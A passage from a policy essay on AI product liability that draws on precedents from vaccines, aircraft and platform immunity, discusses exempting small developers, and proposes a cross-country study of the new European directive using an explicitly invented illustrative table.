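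### Vaccines, aircraft and platforms

The vaccine case would fit model providers better than app developers. Vaccine makers left a market in which each needed an expensive licensed factory and buyers wanted few suppliers. Model providers also have enormous fixed costs and few serious rivals, whereas an app developer pays for its most expensive input, access to a model, by usage and can serve a niche with a handful of staff.

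The vaccine program's no-fault fund carries over to AI more easily than the finding about exits. About 60% of the program's awards are settlements, in which the government has not found that the vaccine caused the injury. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) treats such a fund as a complement to fault-based liability where nobody can establish which firm in a chain caused the harm. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, sketches a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation that would replace state lawsuits for some AI harms, but not for bad financial or legal advice. It would relieve a small developer of most of its legal costs. However, nobody could list the injuries from every app built on a language model, as officials could list the known injuries from a dozen vaccines. Like the vaccine tax, a flat levy per user would also charge careful and careless firms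 the same amount.

The 18-year limit on claims against aircraft makers helped companies with thousands of old planes in the air. If a developer replaces its app every year and users abandon each version within three years, even a ten-year limit removes none of its liability. Such a limit could still help developers whose AI systems are built into durable goods such as tractors or implants.

Aircraft owners also took more care once they could no longer sue, and the same might happen where users supervise the machine. Galasso and Luo argue for keeping some liability on users such as surgeons who operate with robots, so that they train properly and plan for breakdowns. They expect the burden to move to producers as machines need less supervision. The finding seems less likely to carry over to users who can do little to protect themselves, such as a care home resident told to take a second pill.

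Opponents of AI liability cite platform immunity most often as a precedent. The Hyperdimensional newsletter points out that COVID-19 vaccines, rocket launches, mobile phone towers and social media all had some protection from lawsuits, and that software has mostly avoided them. The list is selective, since device makers kept inventing under heavy liability, and large manufacturers with higher liability costs did more research, up to a point. Success may also lead to protection, because an important industry has more influence over legislators.

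The immunity itself covers other people's posts, but an AI product produces its own output. Keenan and colleagues note that the Character.AI case applied the same reasoning to a chatbot that recent lawsuits applied to social media design. The procedural lesson does carry over, because early dismissal would also cut the cost of a weak injury claim.

### Should small firms be exempt?

Engine, a start-up lobby group, argues that making AI start-ups liable for what others do with their tools would expose them to expensive lawsuits over things they cannot control. Small companies in general seem to worry about legal fees at least as much as damages. In a 2025 survey by the research firm GlobalData, 54.1% of small and medium-sized businesses wanted insurance for legal fees from lawsuits over AI-related decisions, more than wanted any other type of cover, according to Life Insurance International.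 An exemption from this liability would also help newcomers challenge established firms, which can spread the cost of a legal defence over far more sales.

An exemption from damages is worth less than it sounds, however, because the pill app's maker can't lose more than its €300,000 whatever the court awards. If the law exempted the maker, a care home resident in the US who could not hold the provider liable would lose the little she might have collected. In Europe, the provider would owe the full €2m instead of €1.7m. Health apps would then become unprofitable for it at a yearly accident risk of 1.5% rather than 1.8%, giving it slightly more reason to drop them. The care home might also prefer a larger supplier that could share the cost of a claim.

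The case against exempting small developers is mainly about safety. Where several firms can each prevent a harm, any of them that faces no liability will do too little, and small developers already face less liability than they should. A size limit also invites avoidance. A firm with 49 employees has a reason not to hire a fiftieth, and a large company has a reason to put its riskiest product in a small subsidiary, as the tanker owners did. Counting linked companies together, as the European directive does for its contract waiver, would stop large companies from using subsidiaries this way.

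Some objections to liability apply to firms of every size. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability can make injury insurance so much more expensive for the people it protects that they end up worse off, even if products become somewhat safer. This is a reason to prefer negligence, but not to treat a small firm's victims differently.

Others would move liability up the chain. One of the Future of Life Institute's model bills would make developers of the most powerful systems strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Another, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would classify leading AI models as products and allow joint and several liability along the chain, meaning that a victim can claim the whole loss from any liable firm. That protects victims when a start-up is insolvent, but it could also make a solvent small developer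 pay for harm caused by a fault in the model.

The implant episode suggests the opposite remedy, since Congress revived supply by protecting suppliers from liability. Galasso and Luo recommend such exemptions only for narrow cases, because an exempt supplier has no reason to screen its customers. They cite theoretical work by Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier, who conclude that suppliers should cover what a bankrupt producer can't pay if the suppliers can judge and price the risk efficiently. Providers can see far more of their customers' conduct than DuPont could, and none has left a market over lawsuits, so there is little case yet for exempting them. If that changed, the 1998 act would be a reasonable template.

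Regulation before release may be no easier on small firms than liability, since approval was costly for new device makers. Ramakrishnan (2026) considers liability alone inadequate for the most advanced models and wants independent experts to check that the developers of those models investigate the risks properly. Such rules would mostly not affect firms that only build on those models.

The evidence supports reducing the cost of a defence more than it supports reducing damages. Early rulings on a few decisive facts, or limits on how much evidence a ten-person firm must prepare, would help careful small firms most, because a firm that has done nothing wrong loses only its legal costs. A careless firm would still owe damages, up to what it could afford to pay.

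### A test in Europe

The new European directive will allow a better test than anything so far. Galasso and Luo note that business groups opposed it mainly because they expected it to harm innovation. Member states are adopting it at different times, much as American states did with the damage caps that Galasso and Luo studied. Germany and Hungary have their laws ready, but Austria and Spain do not. Researchers could compare small developers' behaviour in countries that adopted early and late, before and after each law took effect.

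Researchers should classify developers by where they sell, because German rules apply to a Spanish firm with German customers but not to a German firm that sells only in Spain. App stores list products country by country, so researchers could see whether a firm launches in Spain but not in Germany, or leaves a risky feature out of its German version.

The spread of AI could hide the law's effect, especially if AI spreads faster in some countries than in others. A second comparison, with software that can cause only financial loss, would help, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss and so should not affect that software. The invented figures below show how many apps small firms launch in the year before and the year after a country adopts the law early.

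| Country | Apps that could injure someone | Apps that could only lose money |
|---|---|---|
| Early adopter | 100 → 110 (+10%) | 200 → 260 (+30%) |
| Late adopter | 50 → 55 (+10%) | 100 → 110 (+10%) |

Launches of apps that could injure someone grew by 10% in both countries, but the early country had a stronger boom. There, launches of these riskier apps grew 20 percentage points less than launches of other apps, while in the late country the two groups grew at the same rate. The law would therefore have cut growth in the riskier apps by about 20 points, an effect that comparing only those apps would miss.

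The design has several weaknesses:

- Judges in late countries should already be leaning towards the new rules, which would make the measured effect too small.
- Firms have known the start date since 2024 and may rush products out before 9 December 2026, so launches could dip afterwards for reasons that won't last.
- Most of the late countries may catch up within a year or two, while an injury claim can take longer than that to reach court.
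- Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania are small markets, so much of the result would rest on Germany.

Besides launch counts, researchers would need injury reports, to see whether the missing apps were dangerous, and insurance quotes for firms of different sizes. Records of which providers restrict medical or children's apps in which countries would give the first direct evidence on supplier withdrawal. Much of this information disappears when a firm closes or an app leaves the store, so somebody has to start collecting it now.
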